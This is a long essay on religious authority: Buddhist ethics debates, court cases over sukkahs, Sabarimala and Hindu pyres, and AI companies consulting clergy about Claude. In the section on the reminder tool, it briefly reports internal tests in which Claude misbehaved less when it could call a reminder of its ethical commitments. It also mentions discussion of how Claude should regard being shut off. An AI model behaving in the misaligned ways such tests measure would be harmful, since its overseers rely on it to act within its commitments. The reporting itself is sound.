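Western Buddhists made larger mistakes. Cabezón found two who wrote online that Buddhism has no list of forbidden sexual practices. A third, reviewing a translation of Tsongkhapa's book, doubted that its teaching on sex was true to Tibetan Buddhism, although the Dalai Lama was still consulting the book.

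Cabezón took up the Dalai Lama's request for research. He found that in the earliest scriptures sexual misconduct means only adultery, defined as a man taking another man's wife. The longer rules, which list improper partners, organs, times and places, do not appear before the third century CE. Celibate monks wrote these rules, and Cabezón thinks they borrowed the categories from the Vinaya, where the categories helped determine whether a monk had broken his vows, and applied them to married laymen.

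Showing when a rule arose weakens it only for people who accepted it because of its age. Cabezón's dates are strong evidence against the claim that the Buddha himself gave laymen this list. But a Tibetan monk may follow the list because great Indian commentators taught it, even though he knows they lived centuries after the Buddha. Samdhong Rinpoche relied on later commentators in the same way at Hamburg. An early date also doesn't make a rule just. Cabezón prefers the older, simpler rule but still calls it unjust, because it treats the husband as the injured party and ignores what the woman wants.

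Cabezón's explanation of why the list arose is more damaging than its date. If monks extended to laypeople some distinctions that made sense only for men sworn to celibacy, the original reasons for the rules never applied to laypeople. The explanation is less certain than the dating, because he infers the monks' reasoning from the resemblance between the two sets of rules. A defender could also still propose new reasons for the rules.

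Cabezón also argues, separately from the history, that nobody can give a good Buddhist reason for the detailed rules about sex. Adultery harms people, but it is hard to see whom a married couple harms by having sex in the afternoon. Buddhists can assess this argument without knowing Sanskrit or Tibetan. Cabezón makes it as a Buddhist "theologian" (his word) who wants to argue with the tradition's great authors without dismissing them. *We Must Not Accept Crumbs* (Das, 2017), a response to another of Cabezón's articles, suggests that gay Buddhists might be safer with a secular approach.

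### Mindfulness without precepts

Many people now learn Buddhist meditation in offices and hospitals, from teachers who do not ask them to take any precepts. Ronald Purser, a management professor and longtime Buddhist practitioner, and the Buddhist writer David Loy criticised this trend in *Beyond McMindfulness*, published in the Huffington Post in July 2013. They argued that in the Buddhist tradition mindfulness is "not merely an ethically-neutral technique" for reducing stress, and that it depends on how people speak, act and earn their living.

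Buddhist tradition teaches mindfulness together with ethics. The Buddha's eightfold path includes right speech, right action and right livelihood as well as right mindfulness. That doesn't settle whether employees are worse off for learning meditation without the rest. If a company overworks its staff and offers them breathing exercises instead of shorter hours, a researcher could find out whether the staff complain less or treat customers better. A monk who has meditated for thirty years would have no special knowledge of the answer.

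Loy and Purser accepted that teachers might understandably separate mindfulness from Buddhism in a secular setting. They objected more to the marketing. According to Tricycle's *Trike Contributing Editor David Loy Takes on McMindfulness*, they said promoters call their teaching Buddhist-inspired and then assure corporate clients that it is purely secular. The complaint is fair, because a teacher who does both is using Buddhism's reputation without accepting its demands. It applies less to a nurse who teaches patients to watch their breath and never mentions the Buddha.

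Some defenders of modern mindfulness were unimpressed by the critique. Vince Horn, a co-founder of Buddhist Geeks, complained in a reply reproduced in the MetaFilter discussion *McMindfulness* that it "stops at critique" and offers nothing to replace what it attacks. Patheos quotes a writer who thought that Buddhists had lost control of the word, and that if some people used mindfulness to calm down, "Good for them." Neither reply shows that Buddhists traditionally used the term to mean mindfulness without precepts, though this need not matter to people who only want to sleep better.

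Lele's *McMindfulness and Engaged Buddhism* (2019) accepts that modern mindfulness is less traditional, but argues that the critics' own "engaged Buddhism", which seeks social and political change, is also an innovation. If Lele is right, Purser cannot reject corporate mindfulness merely for being new. Purser can still reject it for doing harm, which is closer to the argument of his later book. Tricycle describes the book as accusing corporations of using mindfulness to advance a neoliberal agenda, though the magazine found Purser more balanced in an interview.

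### Does Buddhist ethics fit a Western theory?

Buddhist authors wrote a great deal about conduct but seldom set out a general theory of what makes an action right. Professors have tried to supply one. Damien Keown, in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics*, compared Buddhist ethics to Aristotle's virtue ethics, in which good actions express good character and form part of a good life. Moral Apologetics' *The Possibility of Virtue in Christianity and Buddhism* lists the resemblances Keown saw, including the goal of ethics and the psychology of moral choice.

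Charles Goodman replied that Buddhist ethics is closer to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results for everyone affected. He asked how the Buddha, or later authors such as Śāntideva, would answer Western debates if they came to understand them (Patheos' *Studies in Buddhist ethics 6*), but Goodman has to supply the answer himself.

The two readings differ on why anger is unwholesome. Buddhist texts describe anger as unwholesome and warn that it leads to suffering. Goodman's reading fits better if anger is unwholesome because it leads to suffering, and Keown's fits better if anger leads to suffering because it is already unwholesome. The texts mostly do not specify which is meant, perhaps because no one had raised the question when they were written.

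The same difficulty arises in a well-known Mahayana story about a ship's captain, the Buddha in an earlier life, who kills a robber to stop him from murdering five hundred merchants. A consequentialist will notice the number of lives saved, while a virtue ethicist will notice the captain's compassion, even for the robber, whom he wants to save from the hell that awaits a mass murderer. A reader who knows whether a professor calls Buddhist ethics consequentialism or virtue ethics can guess which part of the story he will stress, but she can't infer from that label whether a Buddhist soldier may shoot.

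Garfield, in *Buddhist Ethics*, rejects both labels, though he sees points of contact with each. He calls Buddhist ethics a "moral phenomenology", meaning that it concerns how we experience ourselves as agents and other people as moral fellows. On this reading, someone who stops seeing a rude colleague as an enemy has improved morally before she does anything. Garfield's account explains why Buddhists who write about ethics spend so much time on meditation, but it explains less well why the Vinaya specifies how many monks must attend an ordination.

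Specialists can test some of these claims against the texts. Several have disputed Keown's interpretation of key terms, including *kusala*, which translators render as "wholesome" or "skilful" (Patheos' *Studies in Buddhist ethics 5*). *The Consequences of Consequentialism* (2014) rejects Goodman's label for the early scriptures but assumes, as he does, that the Buddha's scattered remarks fit together into one system. That assumption is harder to defend for a tradition with several monastic codes and more than two thousand years of authors. Stephen Harris (2014) questioned whether philosophers can distinguish the three main Western moral theories precisely enough to classify Śāntideva under one of them.

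Labels can also hide differences. Lele's *On the very idea of Buddhist ethics* (2016) objects that "virtue ethics" covers both Aristotle and the Stoics, and that Buddhists are in many respects closer to the Stoics. Aristotle thought a good person gets angry at the right time and in the right amount, whereas the Stoics, like Śāntideva, wanted to be rid of anger. Someone told that Buddhist ethics is "like Aristotle's" could therefore misunderstand the Buddhist view of anger. Lele adds that analytic philosophers are interested above all in how to make a single decision, which may not have been the main concern of writers who were training monks.

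These works also cover fewer traditions than the word "Buddhist" in their titles suggests. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Buddhist Ethics* recommends Garfield's book as an introduction to Indian and Tibetan traditions, but notes that it has very little about East Asia beyond some references to the Vietnamese monk Thich Nhat Hanh. A hospital in Taipei would therefore need to consult another authority for advice about a Buddhist patient.

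## Courts that had to choose between religious experts

Judges have to decide a case even when experts disagree about the religion involved. British judges in India relied first on pandits and then on translated books. Modern courts have tried other solutions. Canada's Supreme Court asks only whether a claimant's belief is sincere, while Indian judges decide for themselves what a religion requires. An English judge heard experts on Hinduism and then set a fairly low standard for the claimant.

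### Two rabbis and a balcony in Montreal

In September 1996 Moïse Amselem built a hut, or *sukkah*, on the balcony of his Montreal flat. The Bible tells the Israelites to live in booths during the autumn festival of Sukkot. Chan recounts in *The Duelling Narratives of Religious Freedom* that the owners' association, Syndicat Northcrest, asked him to remove it because he had signed bylaws that banned "constructions of any kind" on balconies. The next year the association offered its Orthodox Jewish residents a shared hut in the garden. They refused and built on their balconies anyway, so the association asked a Quebec court for an injunction.

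Each side called a rabbi. According to The Forward's *Canada's Court Weighs Religious Freedom*, Moïse Ohana, who led a Montreal congregation, testified for the residents that setting up a sukkah is an essential practice. He said a shared sukkah would not do because the "exceptional hardship" of leaving home to reach it would spoil the enjoyment the festival requires. Barry Levy, a rabbi and professor of Jewish studies at McGill University, testified for the association that exceptional hardship was irrelevant in Jewish law and that having a sukkah on one's own balcony was a matter of convenience.

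Levy and Ohana were both trained insiders, and they disagreed about a norm. Levy had the better sources on whether each Jew needs his own sukkah, since the Talmud records the view that all Israel could sit in a single one. But if The Forward reports him accurately, he went too far about hardship, because the Talmud also excuses people who would be miserable staying in the sukkah. That exemption does little to support Ohana's position, since it releases a Jew from the duty to stay in a sukkah without requiring him to build one on his balcony.

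The trial judge preferred Levy's evidence. He held that religious freedom protected only practices that the residents' religion required, and concluded that practising Jews did not have to put up their own huts. Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld the injunction, mainly because the residents had given up their claim by signing the bylaws. B'nai Brith Canada, a Jewish advocacy group, then joined the case to object that the trial judge had taken sides between rabbis. Its lawyer gave the example of an Orthodox employee whose Reform employer dismisses him for refusing to work on the Sabbath. The employer could call a Reform rabbi to testify that working is fine after a morning at synagogue.

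In 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the residents by five votes to four. The majority wrote that the state was in no position to be "the arbiter of religious dogma" (discussed in the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Wading into Murky Waters*, 2018). Under the majority's test, a claimant must show that he sincerely holds a belief, or follows a practice, connected with religion. He need not show that his religion requires it or that its officials agree. The judge checks only briefly that the belief is in good faith, "neither fictitious nor capricious", and does not hold the claimant's past conduct against him, because beliefs change. The claimant must also show that the interference with his belief or practice is more than trivial. The judge then weighs his freedom against other people's rights. Here the majority thought that huts standing for nine days a year intruded very little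 on the neighbours' property and safety.

The association's lawyer had argued that the residents said under cross-examination that God commanded them to have a sukkah somewhere, not necessarily on the balcony. The majority answered that freedom of religion covers voluntary acts of faith as well as obligatory ones.

Three of the four dissenting judges would have required the residents not only to be sincere but also to connect their practice to "a religious precept that follows from a text or another article of faith". The fourth, Justice Binnie, accepted that the huts fell within religious freedom but gave more weight to the contract the residents had signed.

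A precept requirement would let landlords and employers look up religious obligations in advance, and it would make it harder for people to invent them. But judges applying it would have to hear Ohana and Levy again and choose between them. It would also fail believers whose own clergy think them mistaken, who are often the people who most need a court. The sincerity test protects these believers and spares judges a rabbinic dispute they are poorly trained to settle. One drawback is that almost any sincere claim passes the first stage, so courts really decide the case when they weigh the claim against other people's rights.

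Chan objects instead that the majority described religion as a matter of personal conviction, self-definition and spiritual fulfilment, whereas many believers see it as obedience to a law they did not choose. A Jew who asks a posek for a ruling and then reluctantly follows it might hardly recognise his religion in the judgment that protects him. Moon (2005), in *Religious Commitment and Identity*, finds a tension in the ruling. If religious practices deserve protection because individuals choose them, a neighbour who wants to grow tomatoes might ask why he can't have a greenhouse on his balcony. Protecting religious practices specially suggests that they matter because they connect a person to a community, but the majority had refused to consider the community's views.

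### Indian judges and "essential" practices

India's constitution protects religious freedom but lets the state regulate secular activities connected with religion, so judges have to tell religious activities from secular ones. The Supreme Court did this in 1954 in a case about Shirur Mutt, a Hindu monastery whose affairs officials in Madras wanted to supervise. The court said that the state may regulate activities that are "economic, commercial or political in their character" even when they accompany religious practices. LiveLaw's *Sabarimala Reference* (2026) reproduces this passage, which Solicitor General Tushar Mehta read out in April 2026. The court also said that what is essential to a religion should be determined mainly from its own doctrines.

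In the 1961 Durgah Committee case, which concerned a Muslim shrine, the court remarked that the constitution protected only practices that were "essential and integral" to a religion. Bakshi (2026), in *Sabarimala Reference*, points out that this was an obiter dictum, a comment that was not needed to decide the case. After 1961, judges increasingly asked whether a religion could do without a practice, instead of whether the practice was religious or secular. The new question required more knowledge of the religion. A judge can see that how much rice to offer a god is a religious matter and what to pay the grocer is a secular one without knowing whether Hinduism could do without the offering.

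The best-known ruling concerns Sabarimala, a hilltop temple in Kerala that by custom excluded women between the ages of 10 and 50. Many devotees explain the custom by saying that the temple's god, Ayyappa, is celibate there. In September 2018 five judges ruled four to one that the exclusion was unconstitutional. According to The New Indian Express' *Supreme Court reserves judgement on review pleas on Sabarimala reference case*, the majority held that an exclusion based on menstruation could not be an essential religious practice, and struck down the state rule that allowed it. Indu Malhotra, the only woman among the five, dissented. She thought a religious community should decide for itself what is essential to its religion.

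If the judges thought that women's equality overrides the custom, they did not need to know whether the custom was essential to Ayyappa's worshippers, because equality would override it either way. The doctrine's appeal is political, since believers may accept a reform more easily if judges tell them that their religion never demanded the old practice. Bentinck said much the same when he banned widow-burning in 1829. But judges then present a decision about equality as a finding about Hinduism, which worshippers who know the temple well can reasonably reject.

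Worshippers and others asked the court to reconsider. In November 2019 the judges voted three to two to keep the petitions pending and refer seven general questions about religious freedom to a larger bench, without confirming or reversing the ruling. According to LiveLaw, one question is whether someone outside a religious group may challenge its practices through a public interest petition. The Indian Young Lawyers Association had brought the original case.

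Nine judges began hearing arguments on 7 April 2026. On the first day Mehta, for the national government, urged them to move away from the essential practices test (Supreme Court Observer, *Sabarimala Reference* reports). K. Parameshwar, a lawyer appointed to advise the judges, said the test was meant to separate the secular from the religious but had become a threshold for judging religions. He gave the example of tribal religion (Saxena 2026, *'Essential Religious Practice Doctrine Is Elitist'*). A tribe may have rites that it traces to no doctrine, so it has nothing to show a judge who asks which of them are essential. Justice Sundresh agreed that the test was elitist. Justice Nagarathna wanted to keep it as "an aid, not a test", which judges could use to recognise that a practice is religious but not to deny a practice protection (Hindustan Times, *Nine-judge SC bench reserves verdict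 in Sabarimala reference*).

Rajeev Dhavan, a lawyer for opponents of the 2018 ruling, argued that judges should not act as "pope or priests". Chief Justice Surya Kant replied that judges could not give up their power to review practices that violate fundamental rights, according to The Telegraph (India)'s *Supreme Court reserves verdict on Sabarimala women entry ban after hearings*. Both men could be right, because judges can forbid a practice that harms someone without ruling on its place in the religion, just as they would forbid a sincere believer to beat his children.

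The judges finished hearing the case on 14 May, after sixteen days of argument. By 1 October, Justice Nagarathna was the first to have started writing (Hindustan Times' *Justice Nagarathna first judge to start writing Sabarimala reference verdict*, 2026), though her colleagues may write separate opinions. In late November she hinted that the verdict might come before the court closed for Christmas on 18 December (Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*).

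### Hindu funeral pyres in an English court

Davender Kumar Ghai, a Hindu who grew up in Nairobi and had attended more than a hundred open-air funerals there, wanted to be cremated near Newcastle on an open-air pyre lit by his eldest son. He believed that without this he would suffer devastating effects in the afterlife. In 2006 he asked Newcastle City Council for land. The council refused, because English law allowed cremation only in a crematorium, which the Cremation Act of 1902 defined as a building.

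*Ghai v Newcastle City Council* reached the High Court in 2009. English judges are not allowed to test a belief against scripture or against what fellow believers think. But they protect acting on a belief only if the belief meets what the House of Lords had called "modest, objective minimum requirements", such as being serious, intelligible and compatible with human dignity. The judge, Cranston (2009), also considered whether open-air cremation was central or peripheral to Ghai's religion, and he needed experts for that.

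H. R. Sharma, who headed the department of Veda at Banaras Hindu University, gave evidence for Ghai. He said the ancient texts require an open site for cremation with midday sun, near running water and out of sight of houses, with a consecrated trench beside it. The body is an offering to Agni, the god present in consecrated fire. A gas furnace contains no such fire, so in Sharma's view British cremations served no meaningful spiritual purpose.

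The government called Shirley Firth, who had long studied death among British Hindus. She interviewed 26 Hindus for the case in what she called a "straw poll", and all said rebirth did not depend on an open pyre. One was a priest who wanted an open pyre himself, simply because it was traditional. Firth added that people now used electric crematoria even in Banaras, the holiest place for a Hindu to die. Sharma answered that the crematorium there was for poor families and that Firth's informants showed "an alarming lack of knowledge".

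The two experts largely agreed about what the scriptures say. Firth was reporting what British Hindus believe, and Sharma was stating what Vedic ritual requires, so most of their evidence was compatible. Each also made some claims that were too strong. Firth could not see how Sharma had decided which details in the texts were essential, and Cranston shared her doubt. Firth's 26 interviews were thin evidence about a population of at least 600,000, and some of the people she interviewed later asked to be dissociated from her first report. She did also have her earlier fieldwork.

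Hindu organisations did not settle the matter either. In 2007 the Hindu Council, a network of temples and associations, said that Hindu theology did not require open-air pyres. In February 2009, after reading Sharma's report, it added that the scriptures sanction them and that Hindus who want them should have the choice. An expert hired by one side had thus changed the official position of a body whose opinion was evidence in the same lawsuit. Even so, "sanction" is weaker than "require", and the National Council of Hindu Priests went further, calling open-air cremation the only method it could officially endorse. It admitted, however, that it knew of no practising priest in Britain with the relevant training in last rites.

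Cranston listed his doubts about Ghai's evidence but found that Ghai's belief was genuine and "sufficiently close to the core of one strand of orthodox Hinduism". He accepted that most British Hindus disagreed, but did not think this was a complete answer to Ghai's claim. Ghai still lost the case. According to Swarb's summary of *Ghai v Newcastle City Council*, Cranston thought the ban was justified because it protected public morals and the many people who would find open pyres offensive.

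A Sikh temple that had joined the case did worse. It acknowledged that open-air cremation was a Sikh custom rather than a doctrine, so Cranston held that the custom was not protected as a religious belief. Yet he had quoted a historian of Sikhism, Hew McLeod, who argued that religion has meaning only as people practise it. Requiring a core of belief favours traditions with texts to cite as evidence, which is close to Parameshwar's objection about tribal religion.

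UK Human Rights Blog's *Hindu wins right to be cremated on a traditional funeral pyre* (2010) explains that Cranston had assumed Ghai wanted a pyre with no structure around it. On appeal, Ghai accepted that his religion did not require this (Estates Gazette reports). He would accept a structure if the fire was a traditional one and sunlight could reach his body. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal held that such a structure could count as a "building" under the Act of 1902, so existing law could accommodate him. The appeal judges did not have to decide anything about Hinduism. Cranston had remarked that a crematorium might have a retractable roof, and if someone had asked Ghai early on whether he would accept one, the court might not have needed the experts.

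The English approach produced by far the fullest account of a religious disagreement, and it let Cranston attribute the belief to one strand of Hinduism without ruling on the whole religion. But it was slow, and he still had to judge what was near the core of a religion he had not studied, a task he admitted was difficult.

### Why a sincere belief is poor evidence of what a religion teaches

The sincerity test concerns one person's belief. If Amselem honestly believes that he should have a sukkah on his balcony, a judge can protect him even if he is mistaken about Jewish law, because the law is protecting his conscience. A neighbour who believed just as honestly that a private sukkah is vain and that Jews ought to share one would pass the same test, but the two men could not both be right about what Jewish law requires. Rabkin (2019), in *Commentaire de la présentation « La définition de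 la religion »*, observes that the Supreme Court, unlike the lower courts, did not address whether building a sukkah is an inescapable duty. Wilfred Cantwell Smith had set a similar limit when he gave each believer final authority only for himself.

People other than judges sometimes do need to know what a religion requires. A prison cook can serve a Jewish prisoner what he asks for, and a judge applying the Canadian sincerity test would tell her to. But when she orders food for prisoners who have not arrived yet, she cannot check anyone's sincerity, so she has to know what Jewish law says and how strictly most observant Jews keep it. According to *An Inevitable "Marriage March"?*, the phrase "arbiter of religious dogma" has become a mantra in Canadian cases. Judges have good reason to avoid that role because they can enforce their mistakes. The cook has less reason to avoid it because she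 cannot make anyone eat. She can ask a rabbi and a professor, and change the order if a prisoner tells her they were wrong.

Rulings like those of the Indian courts are also an unreliable guide to what believers think. In 2018 India's Supreme Court held that excluding women was not an essential religious practice at Sabarimala, but the protests that followed suggested that many of the temple's devotees disagreed. Cranston's judgment on open pyres would be more useful to a funeral director in Leicester, because about thirty paragraphs of it set out the evidence on Hindu belief. They cover which Hindus think an open pyre is necessary, which think it is merely traditional, and which would prefer a cleaner crematorium with room for the family.

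## Whom AI companies have consulted about religion

Cranston named the experts on Hinduism who gave evidence to him and set out what each had said. Companies that build AI chatbots have no duty to name their religious advisers or report their advice, so outsiders learn about them mostly from journalists and the advisers themselves. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, has consulted the most openly. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values* cites a finding in The Economist that religious questions made up roughly 5 per cent of the millions of public chatbot conversations that CEFE AI analysed.

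### Clergy who commented on Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a *constitution* for Claude, which describes the character and values the company tries to give it in training. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that two of the fifteen outside contributors listed in the acknowledgements were Catholic clergy. Brendan McGuire is a parish priest in Silicon Valley with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics. Paul Tighe is an Irish bishop who works in the Vatican's department for culture and education and co-wrote an earlier Vatican document on AI. By June the acknowledgements named seventeen people, including Brian Green, a Catholic who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University. Most of the rest are known for their work on AI, law or philosophy.

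The Associated Press wrote that "a host of religious and ethics leaders" had helped to make the constitution, and National Catholic Reporter (2026) wrote that the three Catholics "contributed to its drafting". The acknowledgements, however, thank the seventeen only for detailed feedback or discussion, and credit the writing to Anthropic's staff and, for some first drafts, to Claude itself. They do not give anyone's affiliation or indicate whose comments the company accepted. Tighe is a bishop and so shares in the Church's teaching authority, but he was not exercising it when he commented on the draft.

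### Two days with Christian leaders

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business to a two-day meeting, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development* reproduces part of the Washington Post's report on the meeting. The guests discussed how Claude should answer people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, how it should regard being shut off, and whether it could be a "child of God".

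These questions call for different people. A priest who has sat with many bereaved families may well know more about how to answer a grieving user than a professor of church history. Whether a machine could be a child of God is a question for theologians, and no one at the meeting could have answered it for all Christians. One anonymous participant said the staff were divided too. Some did not want to rule out that they were creating something to which they owed moral duties, and others did not find that way of thinking helpful.

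Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who directs an ethics institute at the University of Notre Dame, was a guest at Anthropic's meetings and has given the most favourable account of them. She told the Associated Press they were "pretty nerdy" in a good way. The staff first explained their models in layman's terms, and the guests then responded on subjects ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. She had talked to other technology companies and found Anthropic's interest in religion more rigorous than theirs.

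Sullivan runs a $50.8 million grant to develop a faith-based ethical framework for AI, so good relations with AI companies are useful to her. But she has compared the company with its rivals firsthand, which few of its critics have been able to do. Her account is good evidence that the staff listened, but she was in no position to observe what they changed afterwards.

### The reminder tool

Anthropic's post *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, which OSV News dates to 19 May, reports talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from "more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups". Anthropic wrote that it was seeking "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms" and did not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. It hoped that the talks might inform the values it trains into Claude, the behaviours it tests for and Claude's constitution.

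One experiment grew out of these talks, according to the post. In a session with scholars of both neuroscience and character formation, the conversation kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. Someone under pressure to act against her values may turn to a mentor or sponsor as an outside conscience. The researchers gave Claude a rough equivalent, a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to call the tool just before a consequential action, and often noted its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.

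Anthropic did not publish the size of the drop in misbehaviour, the number of runs, the names of the tests, the model it used or the wording of the reminder. It also acknowledged that it had not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of stopping to think. A further test could give some runs a tool that interrupts the task in the same way but returns a neutral sentence. If misbehaviour fell just as far, the content of the reminder would hardly matter. The company said it planned to share more results soon.

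Even a strong result from the experiment would not be evidence about any religion's teaching. The idea that people behave better with a mentor at hand is common to monasteries, the confessional and Alcoholics Anonymous. In describing the scholars who prompted the experiment, the post mentions their research but no faith.

### What the participants say Anthropic wanted

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the consultations were larger and less public than the post suggested (*Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*). Its reporter interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had taken part. Anthropic had brought in dozens of scholars from around the world, and many had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research. Participants included an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, one of that church's highest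 officers. According to the newspaper, Anthropic held the meetings to learn how to apply old moral wisdom to the models and to raise the possibility that the models are conscious.

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of its models, led the effort. He grew up evangelical and has left Christianity. In late summer 2025 he was looking for a Catholic moral theologian who might be open-minded about AI consciousness, a "safe person" to discuss it with, according to The Indian Express's reprint of the article. He found Charles Camosy, a bioethicist who has written about the moral status of animals, through the philosopher Peter Singer. This was a sensible way to find someone to think with about moral status, but it would be a poor way to learn what Catholic theologians generally believe, since Olah picked Camosy for being open to a question that many of them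 would dismiss.

Camosy nevertheless concluded that current models have no significant moral status. He told The Indian Express that nobody had tried to manipulate him or push him towards a view. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer who teaches AI ethics at Ben Gurion University in Israel, gave a different account of a meeting he attended in April. He said that Anthropic had asked for comments on the constitution and on what character would suit Claude's role, but that the talk "drifted to what would be good for Claude itself". He said Olah and his colleagues implied that Claude was very probably conscious. Navon told them that if they believed this, they were "nice slave owners". Olah told the New York Times that he does not know whether the models are conscious. Both accounts may be accurate, since Camosy and Navon were describing different conversations.

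Swami Sarvapriyananda heads the Vedanta Society of New York and belongs to the Ramakrishna Order, whose members had answered *Kali's Child*. In a talk in Dallas in June, he said he had an online interview with Anthropic and then visited San Francisco, where he met theologians, counsellors and mental health professionals (NDTV's *Why Anthropic Invited A Hindu Monk To Discuss AI Ethics* (2026)). He spent "hours and hours" with one of the founders, but his agreement with the company kept him from sharing details of the work he saw, according to NDTV Profit's *A Hindu Monk, An AI Lab And Claude* (2026). Other guests at what the company reportedly called "wisdom tradition circles" included evangelical thinkers, a Sikh human-rights advocate and people associated with African philosophy, according to Business Today's *Anthropic brought a Hindu monk to San Francisco*.

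### New York and Rome

OpenAI joined Anthropic that spring at a roundtable in New York called the Faith-AI Covenant. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised it and planned further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. The guests represented organisations including the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Baha'i International Community, the Sikh Coalition and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America. An archdiocese can speak for its bishop, but the Sikh Coalition is a civil rights group with no authority over Sikh doctrine.

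Joanna Shields, a partner in the project and a former technology executive and British government minister, wants it to produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis warned that religious communities "see priorities differently". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a nonprofit that tests AI systems, called such efforts at best a distraction. Dylan Baker, an AI researcher, objected that people who talk about making the systems good skip the question of whether to build them.

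On 25 May Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, at the Vatican. The speakers included Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and Michael Czerny, the British theologian Anna Rowlands and Olah, according to *Catholic Review*. The Church was presenting its own teaching, and Anthropic attended as a guest. Olah (2026) told the audience that AI needs critics who do not share the industry's incentives. He added that in talks with leaders of many traditions, Anthropic had found one conviction, that if this technology is coming, it must go well. Almost anyone could agree with that, including people who would rather it did not come, so it shows little about what the leaders advised.

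The encyclical says that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and have no moral conscience. Hale (2026), a Catholic commentator, relays a New York Times report that Olah read an advance copy, proposed withdrawing from the event over this passage, and with his team privately urged the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. Hale objects that no company gets to edit Church doctrine, but Olah was entitled to argue his case and the pope to remain unpersuaded. Whether a machine can feel pain is partly a question about machines. Olah is an expert on them, but he says his expertise has not given him the answer.

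### Advice on character and statements of doctrine

A company that asks how people learn to keep their commitments under pressure wants advice on forming character. Good advisers might include a monk who trains novices, a priest who hears confessions or a psychologist. Their standing in a religion matters little, because the company can try the advice and see whether its model behaves better. But when a user asks whether Jewish law allows a certain contract, the company needs someone who knows the law and which rabbis dispute it, because no test of how well Claude behaves would reveal a wrong answer.

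Several participants gave both kinds of advice at once. In *Claude's Constitution*, a critique written at Anthropic's request, Navon (2026) argues that nobody could write down morality as a set of rules that a person with no moral education could apply correctly. He quotes Ecclesiastes, "of making many books there is no end", which the Talmud takes to mean that nobody could finish writing such rules. He therefore supports the constitution's preference for judgement over fixed rules, but warns that someone who understands the reason for a rule can also talk himself out of following it, as King Solomon did according to the Talmud. Engineers can use this warning whether or not they accept the Talmud's authority, for example by testing whether a model breaks a rule more often when given the reason for it.

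Elsewhere Navon states what Judaism teaches. Where the constitution hopes that Claude will care about "the world", he would write "humanity", because he says Jewish thought gives human flourishing priority over animals and the environment. This advice about Claude rests on a claim about Judaism, and another rabbi might read the sources differently. Navon also addresses whose values Claude should have. He answers that the seven Noachide laws, which rabbinic tradition holds to bind all people, form the basis for a universal ethic. He reports the tradition accurately, but one of the seven laws forbids idolatry, and many rabbis have counted the Hindu worship of images as idolatry, so Sarvapriyananda might not have considered this basis universal.

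Swami Sarvapriyananda said that "according to Advaitins" consciousness is present everywhere and needs only something to reflect it, which he thought would not be so difficult to build (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Consults Vedanta Monk Swami Sarvapriyananda On AI Ethics, Consciousness And Alignment*). Advaita is one school of Hindu philosophy, and others reject its account of consciousness. If Claude repeated the remark as what Hinduism teaches, it would make a mistake that Sarvapriyananda avoided by naming the school.

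### Rule books and weighted averages

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". He was describing how the chatbot should behave, and a system with hundreds of millions of users has to behave in a way that most of them can accept. But averaging would fail as a method for reporting what religions teach. For example, an average of the two Muslim councils' rulings on bank deposits would be a ruling that neither council gave.

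In October, the Associated Press asked scholars what these companies take religion to be (*Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong*, 2026). Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, said people conventionally think of a religion as a rule book, an idea that fits scriptural religions, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. He thought a company that extracted moral principles from every religion would favour those three and distort traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Masuzawa, the historian of the "world religions", added that the categories of Buddhism and Hinduism did not originate with the people they describe.

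Keane's criticism applies well to the New York project, since Shields hopes to produce a set of norms. It applies less well to Anthropic, which asked mainly about character. Navon's critique shows that a rabbi may also reject the rule-book view. But Anthropic could be making a related mistake. A monk's character comes partly from decades of living under the Vinaya with other monks, and it is not obvious how much of that character carries over when a company takes only the monk's advice.

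Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought and sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, worries that AI blends religious traditions. He said a living tradition can absorb ideas from others, but does so organically, whereas AI "just throws it all together" (The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral*). The article includes no examples, but anyone could test the claim by asking a chatbot what a Catholic, a Lutheran and a Theravada monk would each say about forgiving a brother who has not apologised. If the three answers differ only in vocabulary, Carozza is right about that chatbot. Anthropic says it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor", which is a promise to keep them distinct, and this test would be one way to check whether Claude does so.

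### The missing list of participants

Anthropic has not published a list of the people it consulted from "more than 15" groups. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the groups represented different religions or included several Protestant churches, or whether any Muslims consulted were jurists, professors or community organisers. They also cannot check whether the company mostly chose people who, like Camosy, seemed open to machine consciousness, or whether it heard from women and minorities within each tradition as well as from its leading men. Anthropic has not reported where its advisers disagreed or which advice it rejected.

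Protecting research does not explain withholding the names, because a list of them would reveal nothing about how Claude works. Anthropic could leave out any guests who prefer privacy. Navon published his whole critique, so the agreements evidently allow participants to disclose their own advice.

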